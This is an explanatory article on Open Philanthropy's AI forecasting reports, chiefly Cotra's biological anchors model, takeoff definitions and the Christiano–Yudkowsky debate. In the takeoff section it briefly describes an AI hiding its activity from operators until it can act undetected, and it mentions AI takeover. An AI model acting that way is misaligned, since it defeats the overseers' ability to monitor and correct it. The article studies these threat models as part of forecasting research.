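# Continuity assumptions in Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines and economic growth

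## The reports, their authors and what "gradual takeoff" means

A continuity assumption is a premise in a forecast that some quantity changes without jumps, for example that spending on computers follows a trend, or that a machine trained with a little more computation is a little more capable. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such premises because nobody can yet observe the systems being forecast. Between 2020 and 2023, staff at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, published six long studies that bear on when advanced AI might arrive and how it might affect economic growth. Where those studies assumed a smooth path, and where they assumed something else, matters in practice. If AI transforms the world gradually, governments and researchers will have years of experience with weaker systems before they meet the strongest ones, but they may have almost none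 if the change is sudden.

### A funder writes down its reasons

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it has directed more than $4 billion of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving to causes including global health, animal rights and AI safety.

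Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, before it had written much to justify the choice. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and led it for many years, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He conceded that this view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations". His main technical advisers were three friends early in their careers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He distrusted expert surveys because he thought most answers were off the cuff, and he found trend lines little more useful. The most relevant trend question he knew of was when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain, but a colleague's review had given several reasons why the answer would reveal little about AI's abilities. Four years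 later, two of the staff reports started from that question.

In the meantime, the informality had begun to bother the people making Open Philanthropy's grants. In a 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky described a funder committing large amounts of money and talent to the hypothesis that this could be the most important century of all, because AI might set off an explosion in growth and science. The hypothesis existed mainly in whiteboard sessions and circulating Google Docs, and none of it was in a form that "a skeptic could look at and criticize". So Open Philanthropy started a programme of "worldview investigations", in which staff wrote up at length the beliefs that most affected its choice of causes. According to *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, the aims were to make Open Philanthropy's own picture more precise and to expose it to "maximal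 critical scrutiny". Open Philanthropy considered it a major benefit if either it or its critics changed their minds. A year later, it called the work "significantly more challenging than expected".

The reports that matter here, with the question each author took up:

- David Roodman (2020): what does the very long history of world output suggest about future growth?
- Ajeya Cotra (September 2020, a draft): how much computation would it take to train a transformative AI model, and when could someone afford it? People usually call this the "biological anchors" report.
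- Joe Carlsmith (2020): how much computing power would match the human brain?
- Tom Davidson (March 2021), on "semi-informative priors": what can the record of other research efforts suggest about the date of AGI, with the technical details of AI left aside?
- Davidson again (June 2021): could advanced AI raise economic growth roughly tenfold by 2100?
- Davidson a third time (January 2023), on takeoff speeds: once AI can readily do a fifth of cognitive work, how long until it can do all of it?

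Open Philanthropy staff wrote these reports, which do not represent an official view of the organization. Cotra (2020) posted *Draft report on AI timelines* to the forum LessWrong with a request for feedback. She warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the key graphics, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". There was still no official view in October 2024, when Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, which lists every report above except Roodman's, stated, "No such view exists".

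Some outsiders do not accept this. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, treats Cotra's estimate as the centre of the funder's position and alleges that beliefs of this kind controlled its funding. Both accounts have some merit. An organisation can have no official date for AI and still make grants on a shared premise, and Karnofsky said in the interview that such a premise drove many decisions. But that premise, that AI could well transform the world this century, is far less specific than any one author's curve. Showing that the funder relied on a particular curve would require evidence about particular grants.

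With her draft, Cotra supplied a working Python model that let readers see other people's forecasts for its parameters. Davidson went further in opening his growth report to outside review. Its Appendix H links to reviews by economists, several of them sceptical, and to his exchanges with them.

### Two different targets: transformative AI and AGI

The reports do not all forecast the same event. Karnofsky's 2016 post introduced *transformative AI* (TAI) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one that a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to cause such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the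 world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages in 2016. Or it could itself be the main cause of the transition, as a sufficiently advanced surveillance or weapons technology might be.

In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that readers kept taking the term to mean something smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human welfare and empowerment across recorded history. On those charts, the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than the effect of the Black Death or either world war. Cotra later defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable to do so. With growth at about 3% a year, that means about 30%. Under this definition, a system counts as transformative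 once it *could* have this effect, even if regulators and slow-moving companies delay the actual growth for years.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a narrower target. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) set out to forecast computer programs that match or beat every human at practically all cognitive work and cost no more than paying a person to do it. AGI in this sense would almost certainly be transformative, but transformative AI need not be AGI, because Karnofsky wanted his term to include systems with uneven abilities, such as one that excels at reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments but lacks many ordinary human abilities.

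### Takeoff and Christiano's test

A date for TAI or AGI does not describe the years just before it. The term *takeoff* covers this period, the transition from AI with a noticeable effect on the world to AI that transforms it or far exceeds human abilities. Writers have chosen different start and end points for it. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate 100%. Davidson's takeoff therefore ends roughly when Bostrom's begins, so a "three-year takeoff" refers to a different period under each definition.

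The definition that most people in this debate argue over measures neither. It comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who published it on his blog in February 2018 in a post that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later went through almost line by line. He calls a takeoff slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes the rest of the definition, which also requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and generalises it to say that whenever the economy doubles in *n* years, it should already have completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by historical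 standards, with the world economy growing at around six times its usual rate for several years before growth sped up further.

Christiano expects this because, before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He argues that the slightly worse AI would itself transform the world, producing growth almost as fast as the better one could.

Yudkowsky accepts a version of the first step but thinks the second is invalid. He expects world output to stay on its ordinary track, growing at perhaps 5% a year, until an AI crosses some threshold and human life ends more or less at once. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was an almost critical pile of uranium and graphite that was useless as a source of power. Moderately capable AI would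 also run into obstacles that have nothing to do with intelligence. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little when approval and manufacturing take most of the time. An AI's behavior could also change abruptly for strategic reasons, since an AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would do well to wait until it could hide all of it before acting. A system that can redesign itself might go from helpful tool to superintelligence inside one laboratory before any of these changes showed up in economic statistics.

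Christiano and Yudkowsky both treat human evolution as an awkward case for gradual takeoff. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will optimise for it at every step, so even their partial successes should be quite useful. Yudkowsky replies that the reason for the jump hardly matters. He argues that relatively few added genes separate humans from apes, so some small design changes must open up many abilities at once, and AI researchers could stumble on one. This single historical case can establish only that such a jump is possible. Their underlying disagreement was about how likely one is in machine learning, where people build and sell the intermediate versions.

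### Progress can be unbroken and still very fast

The words "slow" and "fast" have caused a lot of confusion because a process can be free of jumps and still finish quickly. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing Davidson's 2023 report, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only a little higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski safely. Davidson is a gradualist, but he estimated that AI would take about three years to go from performing 20% of tasks to 100%, and another one to twelve months to reach superintelligence.

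*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff might finish earlier in calendar time than one with a jump. If middling AI systems already help with AI research, later systems come sooner than they would have without that help. Christiano similarly wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, since the date of superintelligence is in dispute and people who expect a slow takeoff usually place the large impacts further in the future. He is right about the comparison, because the argument that a smooth takeoff finishes earlier holds the difficulty of the problem fixed, and the two camps disagree about that difficulty.

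Conversely, steady technical progress can fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and notes that a fast-growing AI part can stay too small to matter until shortly before it dominates. As an invented example, suppose the AI part starts at 1% of world output and grows exponentially, without any jumps, while the rest grows at 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, world output completes a four-year doubling about ten weeks before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins about four months before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff counts as fast.

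"Gradual" describes what Christiano had in mind better than "slow" does. In a *gradual takeoff*, weaker systems have large effects for years before the strongest arrive. Smooth technical progress is part of this but isn't enough by itself.

### Four assumptions to keep apart

The idea of a smooth rise of AI runs together at least four separate assumptions, any of which can hold while another fails.

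*Smooth inputs* means that spending grows and hardware and algorithms improve along steady trends. *Smooth response* means that AI capability rises steadily as those inputs grow. Inputs can be smooth even if the response is not. For example, AI developers could increase spending steadily for a decade and then see a sudden jump in capability.

*Early impact* means that AI short of human level already has large economic effects. A bridge that grows by one span a month but carries no traffic until the last span is in place shows smooth response without early impact. A country road can show the reverse. The council builds a stretch whenever it has the money, so the inputs are uneven, but people drive on each stretch from the day it opens.

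*Research feedback* means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A laboratory that used its best models only for its own research could have strong feedback but little effect on the wider economy. The two camps don't divide over feedback, since Christiano also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. But feedback makes early impact less likely, because the more AI accelerates its own improvement, the less time there is between the first systems with large effects and the last.

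Christiano's two steps correspond to smooth response and early impact, and a gradual takeoff in his sense needs both. Smooth inputs let a forecaster estimate when advanced AI will arrive, by combining a trend in computing with a guess at how much computation is enough, but that date is compatible with a decade of mounting economic upheaval beforehand or with none.

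## How the biological anchors report turns compute trends into a date

In her 2020 draft, Cotra forecast the year in which a developer could first afford to train a single machine-learning model that would be transformative once people ran many copies of it. Training sets the model's parameters, its internal numbers, by running it on a vast number of examples. Researchers measure the computation this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

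Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce that number, and how fast cheaper hardware and larger budgets would increase the number of FLOP a developer could buy. Her date is the year when a developer could buy as many FLOP as the training requires.

Writers such as Ray Kurzweil made a simpler version of this forecast in the 1990s. They estimated the computing power of the human brain, asked when a machine that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000, and mostly arrived at dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra said in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that these forecasts left out the large cost of searching for the right program, without which a computer powerful enough to run a brain is no use. In most of her report, she tries to estimate that cost.

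### From a brain to a training bill

Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Synapses, the connections between neurons, fire about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. More complicated computation may happen inside neurons, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so it would dominate the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much work as a synapse. Many people find this argument too simple for so mysterious an organ. Cotra allowed for a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of uncertainty and told Filan that the estimate was the most important number in the model, because every anchor depends on it.

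Cotra then estimated how much computation a transformative model would need compared with a human brain. The model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which lowers the estimate by perhaps one order of magnitude. But human designs tend to be worse than nature's, so she added about two orders of magnitude. For example, a camera is bulkier than an eye and resolves less detail, and a solar panel captures sunlight better than a leaf but costs far more to make. Her median model therefore uses ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. A model that reads text takes in three or four words in that time.

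A larger network also needs more examples to learn from. Cotra based this relationship on scaling laws, regularities that researchers had measured by training language models of many sizes. She estimated that the number of data points required grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a network ten times larger needs about six times as much data.

That leaves the question of what counts as one data point. A language model predicts the next word and immediately finds out whether it was right. A system learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it learns whether it has won. A student might work on a hard mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer in the back of the book. In evolution, an animal's whole life is a single data point, and the result is whether it reproduced. Cotra called this interval the *effective horizon length*: how long a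 model has to act, in subjective time, before anyone can tell whether it did well. The training bill is then

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points.

The training compute estimate is multiplied by horizon length, so a model that gets feedback once an hour takes 3,600 times as much compute to train as one that gets feedback every second. Cotra ranked horizon length second in importance after the brain estimate, and nobody had studied it directly. She expected it to grow as tasks became more realistic, because systems trained on Atari games in 2015 were optimized for only the next seven seconds, while those trained on StarCraft and Dota in 2020 were optimized for the next five to ten minutes. Developers can shorten it by rewarding a system for intermediate steps, but she was unsure by how much.

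With a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, training would take about 7 × 10³³ FLOP (10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 22 trillion). The 22 trillion is the report's median number of data points, according to a reader's comment under Cotra's later post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Cotra's published median for horizons of this kind is about four times higher, a small discrepancy in a model this uncertain. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP.

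### Six anchors

Cotra did not know which horizon length was right, or whether a brain-sized network was the right comparison. So she made six estimates, each tied to a different biological quantity, and weighted them. The medians and weights below come from *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
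|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
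| Long horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The lifetime anchor represents the hope that engineers could write down a baby's learning algorithm and let it learn. Thirty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to only about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the median by four orders of magnitude, partly because human designs are less efficient than nature's and partly because the lower figure implied that projects already completed should have produced transformative AI. She gave the anchor little weight because machine-learning systems had always needed far more experience than people to learn the same task.

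For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that developers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the baby's algorithm. Epoch AI reports that she assumed about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. The genome anchor is a compromise between these two. It assumes that developers search for a compact set of instructions, as evolution did, but as efficiently as modern training methods allow. Cotra gave it less weight because nobody builds successful models that way.

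Her combined distribution for the training requirement covers about 22 orders of magnitude. She told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective step and attracted almost all the criticism. Some critics were sure the lifetime anchor would work, and others thought that nothing below the evolution anchor would. The median barely moved when she gave all six anchors equal weight, or when she kept only the three horizon anchors, though equal weights did make a real difference to the chance of TAI within five or ten years.

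### Three smooth curves

The rest of the model covers how affordability changes over time, and Cotra openly acknowledged that she had little evidence for this part.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image-recognition programs. It found that the computation needed to match a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for an image benchmark but not for a transformative model, since none existed to measure. She also thought such a model might require progress on several partly separate problems at once. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her admission that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component,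 and later measurements found it to be much faster than she assumed. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" when she set a separate cap on the total gain for each anchor.

The report assumes that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount doubles every two and a half years. Computing had improved by 12 orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years. Cotra thought the trend was slowing but that new technologies such as optical computing might extend it, so she guessed that computing would improve half as much, by six orders of magnitude, over the following 80 years.

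Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly to about $1 billion by 2025, then double at regular intervals until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based that limit on megaprojects like the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI gives the doubling time as two years. In the interview, apparently reading from her spreadsheet, Cotra gave it as two and a half years, with spending reaching the limit around 2050 at close to a trillion dollars.

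Each of these curves has a single value for each year. Cotra used random sampling to carry her uncertainty about the training requirement through to the final answer, but she did not do the same for algorithms, hardware or spending. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought this made the model overconfident. Cotra also left out any outside event, such as regulation or war, that might halt AI research. This is the strictest form of the smooth-inputs assumption, because computing never does better or worse than its projected trend for a decade.

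### The medium-horizon anchor by hand

Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the compute requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years until it reaches its floor of 3 × 10³¹ in 2040. The affordable amount is the budget multiplied by the FLOP that each dollar buys, and in the table both of these double every two and a half years. The trends in the table are exponential up to their limits, whereas Cotra's curves for hardware and algorithms level off gradually.

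| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $4 billion | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 1.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $16 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $64 billion | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $256 billion | 2.6 × 10³¹ |
| 2050 | 3 × 10³¹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | about $1 trillion | 4 × 10³² |

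In 2025 the developer can afford less than a ten-millionth of the compute it needs. By 2040 it can afford one-eighteenth, and early in 2045 it can afford all of it. If its budget doubles every two years instead, it reaches that point in 2043, when one training run costs about $500 billion.

At 2020 prices, $1 billion buys 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 300 million times less than the original requirement. Better algorithms narrow this gap by a factor of 1,000, cheaper hardware by about 1,100 and bigger budgets by about 270. All three are necessary. If hardware prices had stayed at their 2020 level, even a trillion-dollar training run would have fallen short by a factor of 300 after every algorithmic gain the anchor allows. This supports part of the blogger Nostalgebraist's complaint, recounted in Astral Codex Ten, that the model was mostly a wrapper around the assumption that computers would keep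 getting cheaper.

The crossing year is not very sensitive to the size of the target. Once the requirement has stopped falling, affordable computation grows by about 74% a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about four years. This exponential growth lets the report get a usable date from such a vague estimate. However, an error in the growth rates compounds every year, so it can shift the date as much as a very large error about the brain.

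### From a crossing to a probability

The full model repeats this comparison for every possible requirement. For a given year, it multiplies the FLOP a developer can afford by the gain from better algorithms since 2020 to get the *effective compute*. For each anchor, Cotra calculated the chance that the 2020 requirement was no larger than the effective compute, multiplied that chance by the anchor's weight, and added up the results.

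The total probability is about 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. The median falls several years after the crossing worked out by hand because possibilities that require more compute than the medium-horizon anchor get more weight than those that require less. The long-horizon and evolution anchors and the chance that no anchor is enough get 40% in total, while the three anchors below medium horizon get 30%. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050.

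These dates are for when someone could afford the training. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn guessed that it could take up to four more years to engineer and train the model and for it to transform the economy. But Cotra thought developers might build transformative AI more cheaply by combining specialised systems, long before anyone could train a single model to do everything. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the report the most informative forecast he knew of, but thought its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable.

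The probability of TAI rises smoothly over the century because Cotra is uncertain about where the threshold lies, so the curve doesn't imply a gradual takeoff. Under any particular requirement, TAI is out of reach one year and affordable the next. The 50% figure for 2052 is the probability that the threshold will have been crossed by then, rather than an estimate of how transformed the world will be.

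### A threshold where the path would be

Suppose that the medium-horizon anchor is exactly right. In early 2044, a developer can afford a bit more than half the computation needed to train a transformative model. A model trained with that much might already do most of what a transformative model could and be earning billions. It might just as well do very little, like Yudkowsky's pile of uranium that is almost critical. The report's forecast is 2045 in both cases.

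Cotra's model relies on scaling laws, but it does not assume that AI abilities improve smoothly with compute. She used the laws to estimate how much data a network of a given size would need. The laws show that prediction error falls steadily as language models grow, but she never converted prediction error into economically useful abilities, and her model has no scale on which a system could be 60% of the way to being transformative.

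Cotra left out a scale of AI capability on purpose. Many AI researchers forecast by comparing what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, and then extending the line. Cotra called this "subjective impressiveness extrapolation" and distrusted it because nobody agrees on what the vertical axis should measure. One person notes that machines have automated 0.1% of jobs and concludes that AGI is a thousand years away, while another thinks that vision, hearing and language are solved and only need to be combined. The scale might also run from bee to fish to bird to primate, or from baby to toddler to schoolchild. Counting FLOP avoids this disagreement, but forecasting takeoff requires a capability scale, so the model can produce a date but not the path to it.

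The model also leaves out research feedback. Its three curves depend only on the calendar year, so an AI system that falls just short of the threshold has no effect on when the threshold is reached. Davidson's later report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes the original model as one of steady exponential trends and replaces those trends with equations in which progress depends on research effort.

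Spending is a less clear-cut case. Cotra's curve shows what developers would pay if they believed they had a good chance of building some extraordinary system, but she did not say what would give them that belief. It's hard to imagine investors putting $256 billion into a single run unless earlier systems had earned large returns, and Cotra told Filan that a better version would consider how much revenue the industry was returning to investors. The upper part of her spending curve therefore probably depends on some early impact, which her calculation leaves out.

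### How the model handles breakthroughs

Cotra distinguished two kinds of algorithmic progress. One is the steady accumulation of small improvements, which the halving times describe. The other is a breakthrough that reduces the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or insurmountable to a feasible level.

Cotra represented breakthroughs through the 10% chance that none of the anchors is enough. That chance declines gradually to 3% by 2100, and the difference is divided among the six anchors in proportion to their weights. The forecast therefore represents a sudden event as a gradual shift in probability. This is reasonable when nobody knows the event's date, but it has little effect on the result. When Cotra removed this decline during the interview, the probability by 2100 fell from about 80% to 70%, and the earlier decades hardly changed. Removing steady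 progress had a larger effect, lowering the probability by 2100 to 60% and the probability by 2036 from about 20% to 12%.

Cotra could have let the weights on the anchors change over time. The lifetime anchor might have a 5% chance of working in 2020 and a 50% chance by 2080, for example, if researchers gradually learned how to build a system that learns like a child. She considered this but left it out, partly because she would have had to invent the rate of change and partly because she didn't think breakthroughs were an important factor. She thought they could make TAI come sooner but weren't necessary. Her analysis assumes that if some amount of computation within the biological range became available today, people would work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. A reader who gives this assumption only a 10% chance will get at most 10% for TAI this century from the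 model, however much hardware improves. Yudkowsky made the opposite objection, that a change of paradigm would probably make the whole calculation irrelevant before the available computation reached the required amount.

### The gradualism behind the date

Filan asked Cotra whether her analysis implied anything about takeoff speeds. "Not super directly," she answered, and added that it didn't specifically address takeoff. While writing the report, she had formed a clearer picture of the useful systems that might come before TAI, but she said this picture was not in the report.

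However, an assumption about takeoff affected the date. Cotra reduced the probability of every scenario in which a transformative model was already cheap to build in 2020, reasoning that somebody would almost certainly have built one by then if it cost only $1 million. She made no reduction at $30 billion and used a sliding scale between the two figures. People who expected TAI within about five years complained that this excluded their view from the start, and she partly agreed.

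Cotra reasoned partly that investors would already have tried anything so cheap and valuable. She also thought that if a transformative model had been within easy reach, weaker models would already have had more lucrative uses. Here she used the early impact assumption as evidence about the date. Someone who expects AI to be nearly useless until it crosses a threshold can't draw that conclusion from the lack of profitable AI in 2020. Cotra estimated that her forecast would have been at least about five years earlier, and perhaps ten, if she had expected a sudden takeoff and put less trust in efficient markets.

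The model gives only a date, but its 2050 median depends partly on a belief that takeoff will be somewhat gradual. Citing that median as evidence for a gradual takeoff would therefore be circular. By Cotra's account, a reader who expects a sudden takeoff should expect TAI sooner than her median.

### The 2022 revision

Two years after finishing most of the work, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* she put the chance of TAI at roughly 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her 2020 estimate for 2036 was 15%.

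Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work of machine-learning research. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. If people would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster at that point would cut this to one year. Automating a single field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and AI research might also suit systems trained only on short tasks.

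That second point made the lower-compute anchors more plausible. In 2020 she had believed that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would require long horizons. She still had no evidence that a model could be trained to do this with little compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need this ability. She now gave substantial weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of the brain would be enough, with a horizon of around one second.

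Other changes were more mechanical. A dollar in 2020 bought almost ten times as much computation as she had estimated, and correcting this would move the hand-worked crossing from 2045 to 2041. Deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years and had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. She also acknowledged that profitable AI would attract more research money and AI systems might automate parts of the research before they became transformative, so the simple trend lines for hardware and algorithms were probably too slow. She found the few considerations in favour of later dates much weaker.

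The ten-year shift is partly a change in what she thought would be sufficient. It also brought research feedback into her thinking, as the link between AI that can do machine-learning research and AI that can transform the world. She still didn't expect a sudden jump in ability. When a commenter suggested that automated AI research would be one, she replied that coding models already helped a little with parts of the job and would take over more and more complex parts, perhaps quite rapidly. In the post, she considered how much safety research might get done with limited AI systems just before others became capable of taking over the world. She thought this period might last a few months or a year.

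## Whether a paradigm shift would break the compute trend

Cotra's forecast requires someone to eventually pay for a training run like the one she described, or a cheaper version of it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), Yudkowsky argued that nobody would, because researchers would find a different way to build AGI first. The essay is an imaginary dialogue in which he debates forecasters from 1988 onwards and finally a character called OpenPhil. Cotra, Christiano and others answered him in the comments, and Karnofsky published a reply within the month.

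### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of computing power but nothing comparable for knowledge, or for the rate at which knowledge can replace computation. He thinks biology can't supply this missing information, because evolution built the brain by methods completely unlike an engineer's.

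Eliezer Yudkowsky draws an analogy with energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction sounds absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and thinks comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details on either side.

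Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the facts about watts resembled the facts about computation. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, machines would have to be approaching the brain's power consumption just as they began to succeed at vision and speech, and there would have to be no better measure.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute, describes a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and that ships keep getting bigger, so he predicts spaceships for the year when ships reach the size of the Moon. With a little fudging, the trend gives 2052. His method fails because a bigger ship is no closer to leaving the Earth. Neural networks, however, had been getting better at a wide range of tasks for a decade as they grew. Karnofsky was therefore right that computation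 belongs in the forecast, but this doesn't show that a brain's worth of it is the right amount.

### A disputed track record

Yudkowsky also cited a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not appear. Cotra would say that Moravec left out the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky thinks her forecast makes the same mistake with a different biological quantity, and he expects the next forecaster to explain its failure in a similar way.

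Several commenters checked Moravec's book and found that he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010, but thought an ordinary $1,000 computer might not have it until 2030. One passage puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. On that reading, his prediction had not yet failed when Yudkowsky cited it as a failure.

Yudkowsky's other historical argument was Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's 2020 report, with a median of 2050, fits it exactly. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past predictions, and a regression line through all of them matched it poorly. When he dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the fit improved and the typical forecast was 25 years away. So the pattern is loose, and it can't show which of Cotra's numbers,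 if any, she adjusted towards a comfortable answer.

The record of past forecasts also counts against Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's date was too late, since the forecasters he mocks had mostly predicted AI too early. Karnofsky added that if AI did arrive between 2025 and 2040, a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look rather good, at least next to the common assumption that AI wasn't worth thinking about. The history of failed forecasts is a reason to distrust any precise date, but it doesn't show that Cotra's method was wrong.

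### Steady halvings or a new method

Cotra assumed that as algorithms improved, the computation needed for a transformative model would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky's strongest argument in reply was that developers would switch to a different approach rather than make the one she imagined a bit more efficient each year. The new approach might not even have the properties she was estimating.

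Such paradigm shifts, changes in a field's basic method, had happened before. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine-learning contest, combined 107 separate models. A modern engineer would train one larger model instead, but in 2007 nobody had a standard way to improve a single model by using more computation. Deep learning provided one, which almost nobody had predicted in 1988.

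Yudkowsky then applied Cotra's rule to the past. If the computation needed for a given task halves every two to three years, algorithms became around 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. He did not believe what this would imply about the board game Go, which is that a programmer using the methods of 2006 could have reached professional strength with only 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that later did it.

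Cotra replied that she defined the requirement for a given year differently, as the computation a large team of good researchers would need if they had an unlimited budget and two to five years to work on the problem. Such a team could invent new methods in that time. She thought it could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computation, though she wasn't sure how much more. This answers the objection as Yudkowsky put it, but it makes the requirement depend on what a hypothetical team would discover in a few years, which nobody can test.

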